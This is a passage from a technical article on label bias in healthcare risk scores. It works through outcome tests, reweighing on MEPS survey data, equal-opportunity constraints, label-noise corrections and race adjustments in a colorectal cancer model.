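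The error can also hide discrimination. In Raleigh, North Carolina, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of White drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against White drivers. Simoiu and colleagues used a statistical model of 4.5 million traffic stops across the state to estimate how likely a driver had to be to carry contraband before officers would search. For Raleigh's officers, they estimated a threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to be sure which test is right in Raleigh.

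Infra-marginality has a small effect in the worked model. When a tenth of patients are flagged on true need, the gap it produces among the flagged is less than a fifth of m, so it could not account for the 0.47 in the large-shortfall example. It matters more when the groups have unequal spreads. If both groups have the same average need but B's spread is 1.2 instead of 1, a single cut-off on need leaves the flagged patients in B sicker by 0.14.

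Gaebler and Goel (2024) found in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that two weak tests can be reliable together. If a group receives a benefit less often, and its recipients also have better outcomes (here, greater need), the group must have faced a higher threshold. The proof requires that the group's share of people either only rises or only falls as need increases. Bell curves with equal spreads meet this condition. Gaebler and Goel also found that it held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police searches.

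Their combined test detects the bias in the large-shortfall example, where a single spending cut-off flags B less often and B's flagged patients are sicker. It is inconclusive for the small shortfall, because B is both sicker and flagged more often, and ranking by true need would produce the same pattern. For the same reason, it could not have detected the bias at the audited hospital.

It is easier to find borderline cases with risk scores than with police searches or bank loans. An officer's standard is unrecorded, so researchers have to infer it. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that which outcome tests are valid depends on how closely decisions follow the outcomes people would have. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* describes tests that compare people of different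 races about whom the decision-maker is equally undecided. In a flagging programme, the software stores every score and the cut-off is known, so the analyst can find those people in the records and then has to measure how sick they are.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real scores contain errors, a shortfall may differ between mild and severe illness, and need may be more spread out in one group than in the other. The table shows the need gap at the cut-off after changing one assumption at a time. The share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences between patients is r, and the rest is error. The spread of need in B is s when the spread in A is 1.

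| Assumption changed | Gap under one cut-off on spending | Gap under selection parity |
|---|---|---|
| None | d | m |
| The score contains error and ignores group | r × d + (1 − r) × m | m |
| The shortfall grows with illness | The shortfall at the cut-off | m |
| Need is more or less spread out in B | d | m + (s − 1) × z |

**Noisy scores.** High scores are partly due to chance, so patients who have them tend to be less sick than their scores suggest, and closer to their own group's average. Group B has the higher average, so at equal scores its patients are sicker even without a spending shortfall. With half the variation in scores due to error (r = 0.5), a single cut-off leaves a gap of 0.4 in both examples. Parity narrows the gap to 0.3 with the large shortfall and widens it to 0.5 with the small one. These changes are in the same direction as without noise, but half as large.

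A need gap at the cut-off can have causes other than label bias. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found such a gap in a diabetes model that used age and body mass index but left out race. A predicted risk of 1.5% corresponded to an actual rate of about 1% in White patients and 3% in Asian patients. Analysts can look for this problem by checking whether the score is calibrated for its label in each group. At the hospital, the score was close to calibrated for spending, which leaves the spending shortfall as the main explanation for the gap in illness.

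The shortfall in spending on group B might grow with illness, with the health system spending nearly the same on mildly ill patients from both groups but much less on very ill patients from B. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) warn in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* that predictions can go wrong for whole groups when the error in a label is related to the model's inputs, as it would be here.

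Suppose the shortfall in the small-shortfall example is still 0.3 for the average patient in B, but rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of need. One cut-off now flags 10.2% of A and 9.1% of B. Patients in B who only just qualify have a need of about 1.84 and a shortfall of 0.57, so they are 0.57 needier than patients in A who only just qualify. Parity reduces this gap to 0.5, whereas it widened the gap in the earlier example, even though the average shortfall is the same.

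Parity still leaves a gap of m, because the order of patients within B hasn't changed. For a given cut-off, only the shortfall among patients near it matters. An average over all patients, such as the hospital's $1,801 a year, could understate the shortfall among the top 3%. For cases where nobody knows how the shortfall changes with illness, Mikhaeil and colleagues propose building a range of assumptions about the measurement process into the model, to see how much the predictions depend on them.

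Unequal spreads weaken the simple rule about m more than the other changes do. If need in B has a spread of 1.2, then even with m at zero, parity leaves a gap of 0.26 when the programme flags a tenth of patients and 0.38 when it flags 3%, because the very sick are more common in B. Equal averages are then not enough for parity to close the gap, and a stricter cut-off leaves a larger gap. In the large-shortfall example with this wider spread, parity raises the gap from 0.5 to 0.56, although m is still smaller than d.

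The groups' flag rates under a single cut-off still show which group parity will give places to. In that example, with the wider spread, one cut-off on spending flags 10.7% of B and 9.8% of A, so parity takes places from B. In general, if a score ranks patients correctly within each group, parity gives places to the group the score flagged less often, which lowers the need required of that group. Parity therefore can't reduce the need gap at the cut-off for a group that the score already flags more often, whatever the shapes of the distributions.

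**A score that works less well for B.** When Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a diabetes model on inaccurate ages and body mass indexes for Asian patients, its predictions moved towards the average. The model remained calibrated, but it put 97% of Asian patients above the 1.5% screening level, compared with 81% when the data were accurate.

Because a care programme's cut-off is far above the average, the same blurring would lower the number flagged. Suppose B is sicker by 0.3 on average and there is no spending shortfall, but forecasts for B have a spread of only 0.7 because its records are incomplete. A single cut-off then flags 8.5% of B and 10.4% of A, even though patients at the cut-off have the same expected need in both groups. A low selection rate in a sicker group therefore does not prove that the label is biased.

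Parity also has a weakness when the score ranks patients poorly within a group. Some patients in B may live near a clinic and use it often, while others who are just as ill rarely see a doctor. A spending score will tend to rank the frequent users higher, so the tenth of B with the highest scores is no longer the sickest tenth. Suppose the score is exact for A, but error accounts for a fifth of the variation in B's scores. In the large-shortfall example, parity then leaves a gap of 0.11 in average need among the flagged instead of 0.30. The gap is smaller because the flagged patients in B are less sick on average. Their average need has fallen from 2.05 to 1.87, and more of B's sickest patients have missed out.

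## What reweighing did to the flagged group in national survey data

When a spending score flags one group less often than others, the worked model predicts that equal flagging would give that group more places. It also predicts that any real difference in illness between the groups would remain among the people flagged. National survey data allow a rough check of both predictions. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Moninder Singh and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy of IBM Research trained a spending model on the survey data, then trained it again after adjusting the data with a method called reweighing. They reported how sick the flagged people were each time.

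### The survey and the model

AHRQ starts a new MEPS sample, called a panel, every year and interviews its households five times over two calendar years. One member of each household answers for everyone in it, according to AHRQ's *MEPS HC-183* (2017), the guide to the 2014–15 panel. The agency then contacts a sample of doctors and hospitals, mainly to fill in or correct the spending figures. The survey represents U.S. residents living outside institutions and the military, so it includes people without insurance, who are missing from the audited hospital's records.

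Singh and Ramamurthy trained the model on the 2014–15 panel and tested it on the 2015–16 panel, which covers different households. They kept people who identified as non-Hispanic White or non-Hispanic Black and had answered in all five rounds. In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Selection of Patients for Case Management*, Singh (2020) used the same data with hospital use as the label and reported 8,136 people in the training panel and 8,737 in the test panel. With survey weights, each panel represents about 215 million people, roughly 84% of them White.

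The model was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome was whether a person's spending in the second year would be among the highest 10%. The inputs came from the first year:

- age, sex and race
- diagnoses of chronic conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and cancer, and the number of these conditions
- the person's physical and mental health, each rated from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor)
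- limitations in thinking, hearing or vision

Singh and Ramamurthy left the previous year's spending, income and employment out of their model, although all three predict spending well. They reasoned that a care manager can help a patient manage diabetes but can't change last year's bills. Earlier research had also found that models based on diagnoses identified future high spenders about as well as models based on past spending.

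To make the results comparable with the raw data, they ranked everyone in the test panel by score and flagged the top 10%.

### The gap in the raw data

In the test panel, spending in 2016 averaged $5,900 for White people and $4,000 for Black people. Black people nevertheless had worse ratings for physical health, more emergency visits and more nights in hospital, but they had fewer chronic conditions on average (1.80, compared with 1.97 for White people).

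The top 10% of spenders each cost more than about $13,600 that year. This group included 10.7% of White people and 7.1% of Black people. The Black people in it were sicker than the White people, with an average of 3.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.5 and 4.91 nights in hospital compared with 2.61.

The model reproduced this pattern, flagging 10.7% of White people and 6.8% of Black people. If scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, Black people's average score would be about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. This difference is close to the 0.2 in the worked model's large-shortfall example, where equal flagging helps the group with less access to care.

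The people the model flagged had more chronic conditions than the people who turned out to be the highest spenders, but their care cost less. The model's inputs describe chronic illness, so it can identify people with several chronic diseases but is unlikely to predict an expensive accident.

### How reweighing works

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described reweighing in 2012. The method leaves every record and label unchanged but gives each training record a weight, which sets how much it counts when the developer fits the model:

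weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have both this group and this label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually have both. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1, and one that is more common gets a weight below 1.

In the training panel, 10.6% of White people and 6.8% of Black people were in the top tenth for spending. With a population that is 84% White, the weights are:

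| Record | Actual share of people | Share if race and spending were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, high spending | 8.90% | 8.39% | 0.94 |
| White, other | 75.10% | 75.61% | 1.01 |
| Black, high spending | 1.09% | 1.60% | 1.47 |
| Black, other | 14.91% | 14.40% | 0.97 |

With these weights, high spenders make up 10% of each group. Each Black high spender counts about one and a half times as much as a White one.

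Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, worked out what this does to a logistic regression that has group among its inputs. Reweighing adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone in a group:

shift = log-odds of the label in the whole population − log-odds of the label in the group

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are their logarithm. For the MEPS training panel, reweighing shifts the predicted log-odds of high spending by about +0.42 for Black people and −0.07 for White people. A predicted chance of 20% would become about 27.5% for a Black person and about 19% for a White person.

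Everyone in a group moves by the same amount, so the order within each group stays the same. Reweighing therefore has nearly the same effect as setting a lower cut-off for Black people and a slightly higher one for White people, which is how the worked model represents selection parity. The formula is exact only in large samples and only if the regression has the right form for the data. In a real survey, reweighing will also change the model's other coefficients a little.

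### The flagged group before and after

Conditions and health ratings in the table come from the first year, 2015. Use of care and spending come from 2016, the year the model was forecasting.

| Measure | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 10.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
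| Physical health (higher is worse) | 3.55 | 3.90 | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| Mental health (higher is worse) | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Emergency visits | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Any emergency visit | 28.6% | 39.9% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Inpatient nights | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |
| Any inpatient night | 20.9% | 23.2% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| Spending | $17,800 | $16,200 | $18,400 | $16,200 |

Reweighing reversed the selection gap, from 3.9 points in favour of White people to 1.1 points in favour of Black people. The selection rates did not end up equal because the weights equalise the groups' average predicted chance of high spending, while the selection rate depends on how many people in each group have very high scores.

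Singh and Ramamurthy concluded that a simple technique had reduced the bias both in how often the model flagged each race and in how sick the flagged people were. Most of the need gaps shrank, but by very different amounts. The technique left 11% of the gap in physical health, 25% of the gap in emergency visits, 41% in mental health and 73% in inpatient nights. The gap in chronic conditions reversed, and flagged White people now had slightly more conditions than flagged Black people.

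The gap in nights persisted because of long hospital stays. After reweighing, almost the same share of each flagged group spent at least one night in hospital. Dividing the average nights by that share gives about 6.4 nights per White person admitted and 10.5 per Black person admitted, compared with about 6.3 and 11.1 before reweighing.

The averages for Black people fell because reweighing added Black people who were less sick than those already on the list, not because anyone's health had improved.

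The published averages also give a rough idea of who gained and lost places. Among 100,000 people like those in the test panel, reweighing moved about 700 of the 10,000 places from White people to Black people. If the order within each group stayed the same, the newly flagged Black people averaged about 4.3 chronic conditions and 1.9 nights in hospital the following year. The White people who lost their places averaged about 4.0 conditions and well under one night. The figures for White people are less certain because so few lost places that rounding in the published averages could noticeably affect the estimates.

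On these measures, the people whom reweighing added to the flagged group were at least as sick as those it removed. The group as a whole was no healthier, averaging about 4.9 chronic conditions both before and after.

### The remaining gaps resemble those in the population

In the worked model, selection parity leaves a gap in need among flagged people equal to m, the difference in average need between the groups. Singh and Ramamurthy did not compare the gaps among flagged people with those in the whole population, but their figures are enough to do so. Each gap below is the average for Black people minus the average for White people.

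| Measure | Whole population | Flagged, before reweighing | Flagged, after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | −0.17 | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Physical health | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.04 |
| Mental health | +0.03 | +0.46 | +0.19 |
| Emergency visits | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Inpatient nights | +0.12 | +1.26 | +0.92 |

After reweighing, every gap in the flagged group had the same sign as in the population. For example, Black people in the survey reported fewer conditions than White people, but the Black people flagged by the spending model had more conditions than the White people it flagged. After reweighing, the flagged Black people had fewer, as in the population. Reweighing plausibly removed much of the gap due to the spending label and left the gap that already existed between the groups on each measure.

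The sizes of the gaps match the worked model less well. After reweighing, the gap among flagged people is close to the population's for conditions and emergency visits, but nearly eight times as large for inpatient nights. The model assumes bell curves, which describe hospital nights badly because about 93% of people have none in a year and a few have very many. Ratios suit such a measure better. In the whole population, Black people spent 36% more nights in hospital than White people. Among those flagged, they spent 95% more before reweighing and 65% more afterwards, so the gap was still larger than the population's.

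The signs of the gaps in hospital use also differ between the panels. In the 2014–15 panel, Black people had fewer inpatient nights than White people (0.4 against 0.5) and slightly fewer emergency visits. The gap in mental health is close to zero in both panels. The agreement with the worked model therefore comes mainly from chronic conditions and physical health, where the population gaps had the same signs in both panels.

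Undiagnosed illness may also distort the count of conditions, as Singh noted for the same data. If Black people are sicker than their diagnoses suggest, the true gap in conditions after reweighing could run in the opposite direction from the small measured gap.

Singh and Ramamurthy described Black people as sicker "at the same level of predicted risk", but their tables compare racial groups among everyone above the cut-off. They did not report the need gap at the cut-off.

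### How precise the figures are

The study gives no confidence intervals, and the number of flagged Black respondents is small. A rough estimate of that number is possible from AHRQ's *MEPS HC-167 2015 Point in Time P19R3/P20R1 Population Characteristics Codebook* (2016), which covers both panels and lists 14,371 non-Hispanic White and 7,294 non-Hispanic Black respondents. Black people make up a third of this total, twice their share of the population, because the survey oversamples Black households. If the same proportion held among the 8,737 people in the test panel, about 2,900 were Black, and the model would have flagged about 200 of them before reweighing and 320 afterwards.

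With samples of this size, the 3.9-point gap in selection rates before reweighing is too large to be due to chance. The 1.1-point gap afterwards is within the margin of error, which would be about 1.4 points even for a simple random sample and is probably wider because the survey's design is clustered. Black and White people may therefore have had equal selection rates after reweighing.

The average for inpatient nights is the most sensitive to individual respondents. Only about 70 of the 320 flagged Black respondents would have spent any nights in hospital. A single respondent with a 60-night stay would raise the average for the whole flagged group by about 0.2 nights, almost as much as the fall from 2.58 to 2.33 after reweighing.

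AHRQ tells analysts to account for the survey's design when calculating margins of error, and suggests combining panels to study small groups. Singh and Ramamurthy planned to combine panels and called their work preliminary. They tested reweighing on only one pair of panels, so it is unclear how much the results would vary from year to year.

Keeping only people who answered in all five rounds also removed some of the sickest. Of the 15,898 people in the full 2014–15 panel, 180 died during the survey and 60 spent time in an institution. Together they made up 1.5% of the panel, but probably a much larger share of the people a care programme would want to find. AHRQ's guide explains how an analysis can include people who died.

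Reweighing lowered the model's balanced accuracy from nearly 73% to a little over 71%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of high spenders the model identifies and the share of other people it correctly leaves out, so guessing would score 50%. The drop is hard to interpret because accuracy was measured against the same biased label the model was trained on, and at a different cut-off from the top 10%. Despite the drop, average spending among the flagged 10% was slightly higher after reweighing, at about $18,000 compared with $17,600.

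### When reweighing takes places away

Reweighing raised Black people's scores in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) because the survey recorded fewer high spenders among them. The same method would lower the scores of a group with more recorded cases, even if those cases were real.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated this with 3,000 random datasets of 10,000 people for each scenario. They knew who truly had the condition being predicted, so there was no label bias. They varied how common the condition was in each group and whether one group was a minority. They then trained six kinds of model with and without reweighing and classified people as positive when the predicted chance of having the condition was above 50%.

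The results for logistic regression differed sharply depending on which group had more cases:

| Simulated minority (20% of people) | Share with the condition, minority and majority | Change in the minority's missed cases | Change in the majority's missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases than the majority | 7% and 10% | −11.2 points | +2.0 points |
| More cases than the majority | 13.5% and 10% | +6.1 points | Fell |

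The first row is close to MEPS, where 6.8% of Black people and 10.6% of White people were high spenders in the training panel. In the second row, reweighing made the model miss 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. About three-quarters of the narrowing in the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases came from this increase in the minority's rate.

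A minority bears more of the burden because the larger group mostly determines the overall rate. The smaller group therefore starts further from that rate, and its scores have to move more. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every kind of model, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice this.

The simulations assume accurate labels, but Ionescu and colleagues note that reweighing may partly correct the bias if a group's cases are under-recorded. Spending in MEPS plausibly under-records need in this way, but, as in the worked model, spending records alone are not enough to confirm it.

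At the audited hospital, reweighing would probably have taken places from Black patients, as equal selection rates would have. The score there flagged about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. It predicted spending well, so the share of actual high spenders in each group was probably close to those rates. With those rates and a 3% cut-off, reweighing would shift Black patients' log-odds by about −0.42 and White patients' by about +0.07. These shifts are almost the same size as those in MEPS, but in the opposite direction.

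### Later tests of parity methods

Health researchers have tested reweighing several times since, but mostly by checking whether it equalises selection or error rates. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 review, lists results for deaths in intensive care, health costs and postpartum depression. For postpartum depression, reweighing raised the ratio between the groups' selection rates from 0.31 to 0.79, where 1 means equal rates. That study used Medicaid records, and *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review, reports that reweighing reduced the difference between Black and White women more than leaving race out of the model did. Neither result measures whether the women flagged in each group were equally ill.

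A better label can reverse the direction of a model's bias. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used depression questionnaire scores as the outcome for 19,430 patients, so a patient did not need a diagnosis to count as a case. Its models flagged patients from racial and ethnic minority groups more often and missed fewer of their cases. Ionescu and colleagues cite the paper as an example of reweighing being linked to underestimated risk in some groups.

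Newer methods apply parity only where it affects decisions. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) equalise the groups' scores above a chosen threshold and leave lower scores largely unchanged. In the simplest case, a person at the 95th percentile of their own group gets the average of the groups' scores at that percentile. Their example is hospitals that monitor high-risk patients, but they tested the method on law school grades, crime rates and house prices. They measured prediction error and distance from parity, and had no separate measure of need. The method keeps the order within each group above the threshold, so by the worked model's logic it would also leave a real difference in illness among the people flagged.

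Other work still defines the outcome by use of care. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) used MEPS again to compare several definitions of fairness, with ten or more medical visits in a year as the label. A sick person who rarely sees a doctor does not count as a case under this label, so equal error rates could still leave that person out.

*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring need. Its experiment divides a limited care budget among patients grouped by race and defines each patient's benefit from the number of chronic conditions and the medical costs that care could avoid. The objective balances benefit across groups, so it does not require equal flagging rates. Because half of the benefit measure still depends on costs, it could retain some of the spending shortfall.

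## When fairness constraints and group corrections can undo a biased label

When Singh and Ramamurthy reweighed the MEPS data, they in effect treated the whole difference in recorded high spending between Black and White people as an error. Other corrections rest on a narrower assumption, for example that the label misses some high-need patients at random, or that one input is less reliable for one group. When the assumption is right, these methods can recover the list of patients that accurate records would have produced.

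### Equal opportunity and the patients a label misses

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed equal opportunity, a rule that a model should have the same true-positive rate in every group. In care management, this rate is coverage, the share of real cases that the model flags. Unlike selection parity, equal opportunity lets a sicker group have a higher selection rate.

Developers can measure coverage only among patients labeled high-need. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 high-need patients, but only 90 in A and 60 in B are labeled as such. A model that flags half of the labeled patients in each group, 45 in A and 30 in B, has a measured coverage of 50% in both groups, so it looks fair.

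True coverage also depends on the patients the label misses, 10 in A and 40 in B. If the model flags a share u of them, then:

- Coverage of A = 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × u
- Coverage of B = 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × u
- Coverage of A − coverage of B = 0.3 × (50% − u)

| Share of missed patients flagged (u) | True coverage of A | True coverage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 30% |
| 5% | 45.5% | 32% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 40% |
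| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 55% | 70% |

Coverage is equal only if the model flags patients the label missed as often as patients the label recorded. If it flags none of the missed patients, it reaches 45 patients in A and 30 in B. To reach 45 in B, it would have to flag 75% of the recorded patients there, and an auditor using the label would conclude that the model favoured B.

The constraint works when the label misses patients at random within each group, so that the model scores missed and recorded patients similarly. Health records often don't meet this condition, because someone who rarely sees a doctor can have both a missing diagnosis and a low score.

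Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied the same problem in criminal justice, where risk scores predict arrests but courts care about offences. They proved that a model's true rate of missed cases is lower than its measured rate only if the model is more likely to flag an unrecorded case than a recorded one. They thought this unlikely in practice.

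### What the recovery proofs assume

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that equal opportunity can recover the best possible model from badly biased data. In their set-up, the labels are accurate in group A, but each real case in group B has a probability ν of appearing as a non-case, regardless of anything else about the person. The best model flags the same share of both groups and makes errors at the same rate η in each. If mislabelling is the only problem, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased labels is also the best model for the true labels when

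(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population. The first term is the gain in accuracy from flagging the right people in A instead of nobody. The second term is the corresponding gain in B, measured with the biased labels, and it can be negative.

Suppose that η is 10% and the label misses half of B's cases. Then only 45% of the people in B whom the model should flag are labeled as cases. A model trained purely for accuracy would flag nobody in B, because "not a case" would be the better guess for everyone there. Under equal opportunity, it would then have to flag nobody in A either, which would produce many errors on the accurate labels there. With B at 20% of the population, the expression above is 0.62, so the constraint recovers the right model. When B is no more than a quarter of the population and η is below a third, the constraint recovers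 the right model for any ν below 1.

A stricter rule, equalized odds, also requires equal false-positive rates. It fails here because the mislabelled patients in B whom the best model correctly flags count as false positives. Blum and Stangl also rejected selection parity, using an example in which half of B's cases were missing from the data. If the label is wrong but no records are missing, the best model does satisfy parity under their assumption of equal true rates, as in the worked model when m is zero. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derived exact conditions for recovery under each rule in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* They also extended the equal-opportunity result to groups in which some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

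Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal true rates may be unrealistic in some settings. When groups really differ in illness, as they did at the audited hospital, applying the same risk standard to each group usually gives unequal coverage even if every label is correct.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed this in their diabetes example. Among patients with diabetes, offering screening to everyone with a risk above 1.5% misses 1.7% of White patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. Equalising the two miss rates at 0.7% would mean screening White patients above a 0.9% risk and Asian patients only above 2.5%. As with selection parity, some Asian patients who would benefit from screening would lose it.

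A spending shortfall also violates the assumption that label errors are random, because the high-need patients it leaves unlabelled are those closest to the cut-off. In the worked model's large-shortfall example, suppose the label marks patients in the top tenth for spending. A perfect spending forecast then flags every labelled patient in both groups, which fully satisfies equal opportunity, but it flags only 51% of B's high-need patients, compared with 100% of A's.

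Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, calculated the gap that can remain when a model satisfies equalized odds on faulty labels:

true gap in coverage = (flagging rate of recorded cases − flagging rate of recorded non-cases) × difference in the share of cases missed

In the example with 90 and 60 recorded patients, if the model flags 5% of recorded non-cases, the gap is 45% × 30%, or 13.5 points, as in the table's second row. A model that better separates recorded cases from non-cases leaves a larger gap.

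The proof assumes that the model flags missed patients as rarely as recorded non-cases. This conflicts with the paper's description of the errors as random within each group, which would make missed patients resemble recorded cases. The formula is still useful for the case that care programmes should worry about, when missed patients look healthy in their records.

Wang and colleagues also tested the constraint on US census data, with a model that predicted people's income bracket. They flipped 30% of women's labels in both directions and left men's labels alone. Enforcing equal true-positive rates then lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women, so accuracy fell more for the group with accurate labels.

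### Correcting for a known rate of error

If developers know how often the label misses cases in each group, they can correct for it directly, whatever the balance between the groups. When the label misses cases at random within a group, a patient's risk of being recorded as high-need is the true risk multiplied by the share of the group's cases that the label records. In the example, a predicted risk of 12% corresponds to a true risk of 13.3% in A (12% ÷ 0.9) and 20% in B (12% ÷ 0.6). The order within each group stays the same, but patients in B move up relative to those in A.

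Wang and colleagues built this correction into training by reweighting the records. If the label's only errors are missed cases, and it misses a share ε of true cases, each recorded case counts as 1 ÷ (1 − ε) cases and −ε ÷ (1 − ε) non-cases. In group B, where ε is 0.4, these weights are 1.67 and −0.67. The 60 recorded patients therefore count as 100 cases and −40 non-cases, and the −40 cancels the 40 missed patients wrongly counted as non-cases.

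The reweighing in the MEPS study works differently. Blum and Stangl analysed a similar method, which estimates the error in group B by comparing its share of recorded cases with group A's. They showed that it works if mislabelling is the only problem and the true shares are equal, but that it can also miss an error completely. In one of their examples, the label misses half of B's cases and two-thirds of B's non-cases never enter the data. B's recorded share of cases is then 25%, the same as its true share, so reweighing changes nothing.

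Wang and colleagues tested their corrections by adding errors to the training labels of several standard datasets and checking the results against the original labels. On arrest records with four groups defined by race and sex, a model trained on the faulty labels with an equalized odds constraint had an accuracy of 53.7%. Its true-positive or false-positive rates differed between groups by up to 12.9 points. The correction reduced the largest gap to 0.9 points and raised accuracy to 65.7% when it used the true label error rates. When it used estimated rates, the largest gap was 2.5 points and accuracy was 58.8%.

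The correction did not always help. On a small German credit dataset, it widened the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points. Applied to census labels with no added errors, it widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points and cut accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%. The researchers warned that correcting already accurate labels could increase inequality.

### The size of the error is rarely known

A developer usually can't tell from the records alone how large the label's error is, as with the spending shortfall in the worked model. If 60 patients in group B are recorded as high-need, the true number could be 75, with the label missing 20% of them, or 100, with the label missing 40%. A developer who assumes 40% when the true rate is 20% will overstate B's need by a third.

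Some methods try to estimate the error from the data. One assumes that some people are certain to be cases, so if the highest predicted risk in a group is only 85%, the label must miss 15% of cases. Fogliato and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They estimated that arrest records missed 12% to 18% of White reoffenders, depending on the type of model. A related method with a stronger assumption gave an estimate of about 55%. The researchers blamed poorly performing models and assumptions unlikely to hold.

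Wang and colleagues instead looked for people whose label contradicts a confident prediction. In health data, this method would tend to miss patients with sparse records, because the model has little data on which to base a confident prediction that they are ill.

Later methods have not removed the difficulty. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls correction without knowing the true labels or the bias "a crucial unmet need". Fair-OBNC, one of the newer methods reviewed in *GFLC* (2025), corrects labels to bring the training data closer to demographic parity, which again assumes that the groups have similar rates of need.

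One reply is to calculate how much label error would change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, assuming that the arrest records of Black defendants were complete. The score passed a test of calibration by race for rearrest, but it would have failed if only 20 White defendants at one score level had reoffended without being arrested. A second model, which they built from Pennsylvania sentencing records, failed the test but could have passed if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

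By the same analysis, if we assume nothing about the missed patients in the example of 90 and 60 recorded patients, true coverage lies between 45% and 55% in group A and between 30% and 70% in group B. We therefore cannot tell from equal measured coverage which group is better covered.

Outside evidence can narrow the range. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) used differences in how often patients were tested for kidney disease to estimate missing diagnoses. Among patients without diabetes, who were tested far less often, there were 1.55 cases for every one the original model predicted. The correction brought this ratio to 1.01.

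### When a model can tell the groups apart

A biased label does less damage to a group if the model can't easily recognise its members. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* trained models without a fairness constraint after flipping a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, then tested them on the original labels. The table shows how many percentage points lower the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate was than the other group's. The second column measures how well the other inputs reveal a person's group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

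| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Group recognisable from other inputs | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| High income, women | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, non-White people | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

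When the inputs reveal group membership, the model learns a separate, mistaken rule for the group with biased labels. When they don't, it has to use one rule for everyone, and the other group's accurate labels limit the error. However, predictions can then get worse for both groups. In the employment data, the true-positive rate of the group with accurate labels also fell as the number of flipped labels rose. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) found a similar pattern after mislabelling a quarter of one group's positive cases in medical image datasets.

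Leaving out race and inputs that reveal it may reduce the harm from a biased label. When the label is sound but an input is faulty, leaving out that information can increase harm.

### Group terms that correct a faulty input

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a ten-year prediction of colorectal cancer. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, mostly recruited from community health centres in the southeastern United States. Of these adults, 69.1% were Black. The label combined cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys.

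The faulty input was family history, a risk factor that people can report only if they know about it. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of the cancer and 7.2% did not know whether they had one, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. Yet Black participants developed the cancer at a slightly higher rate (1.5% against 1.3%). A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants and no increase among Black participants.

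A race-blind model gives family history the same weight for everyone, so reporting no family history lowers the predicted odds of cancer equally for Black and White participants. Zink and colleagues fitted a second model that included race and let the weight on family history differ by race. In this model, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants with no reported history as for similar White participants.

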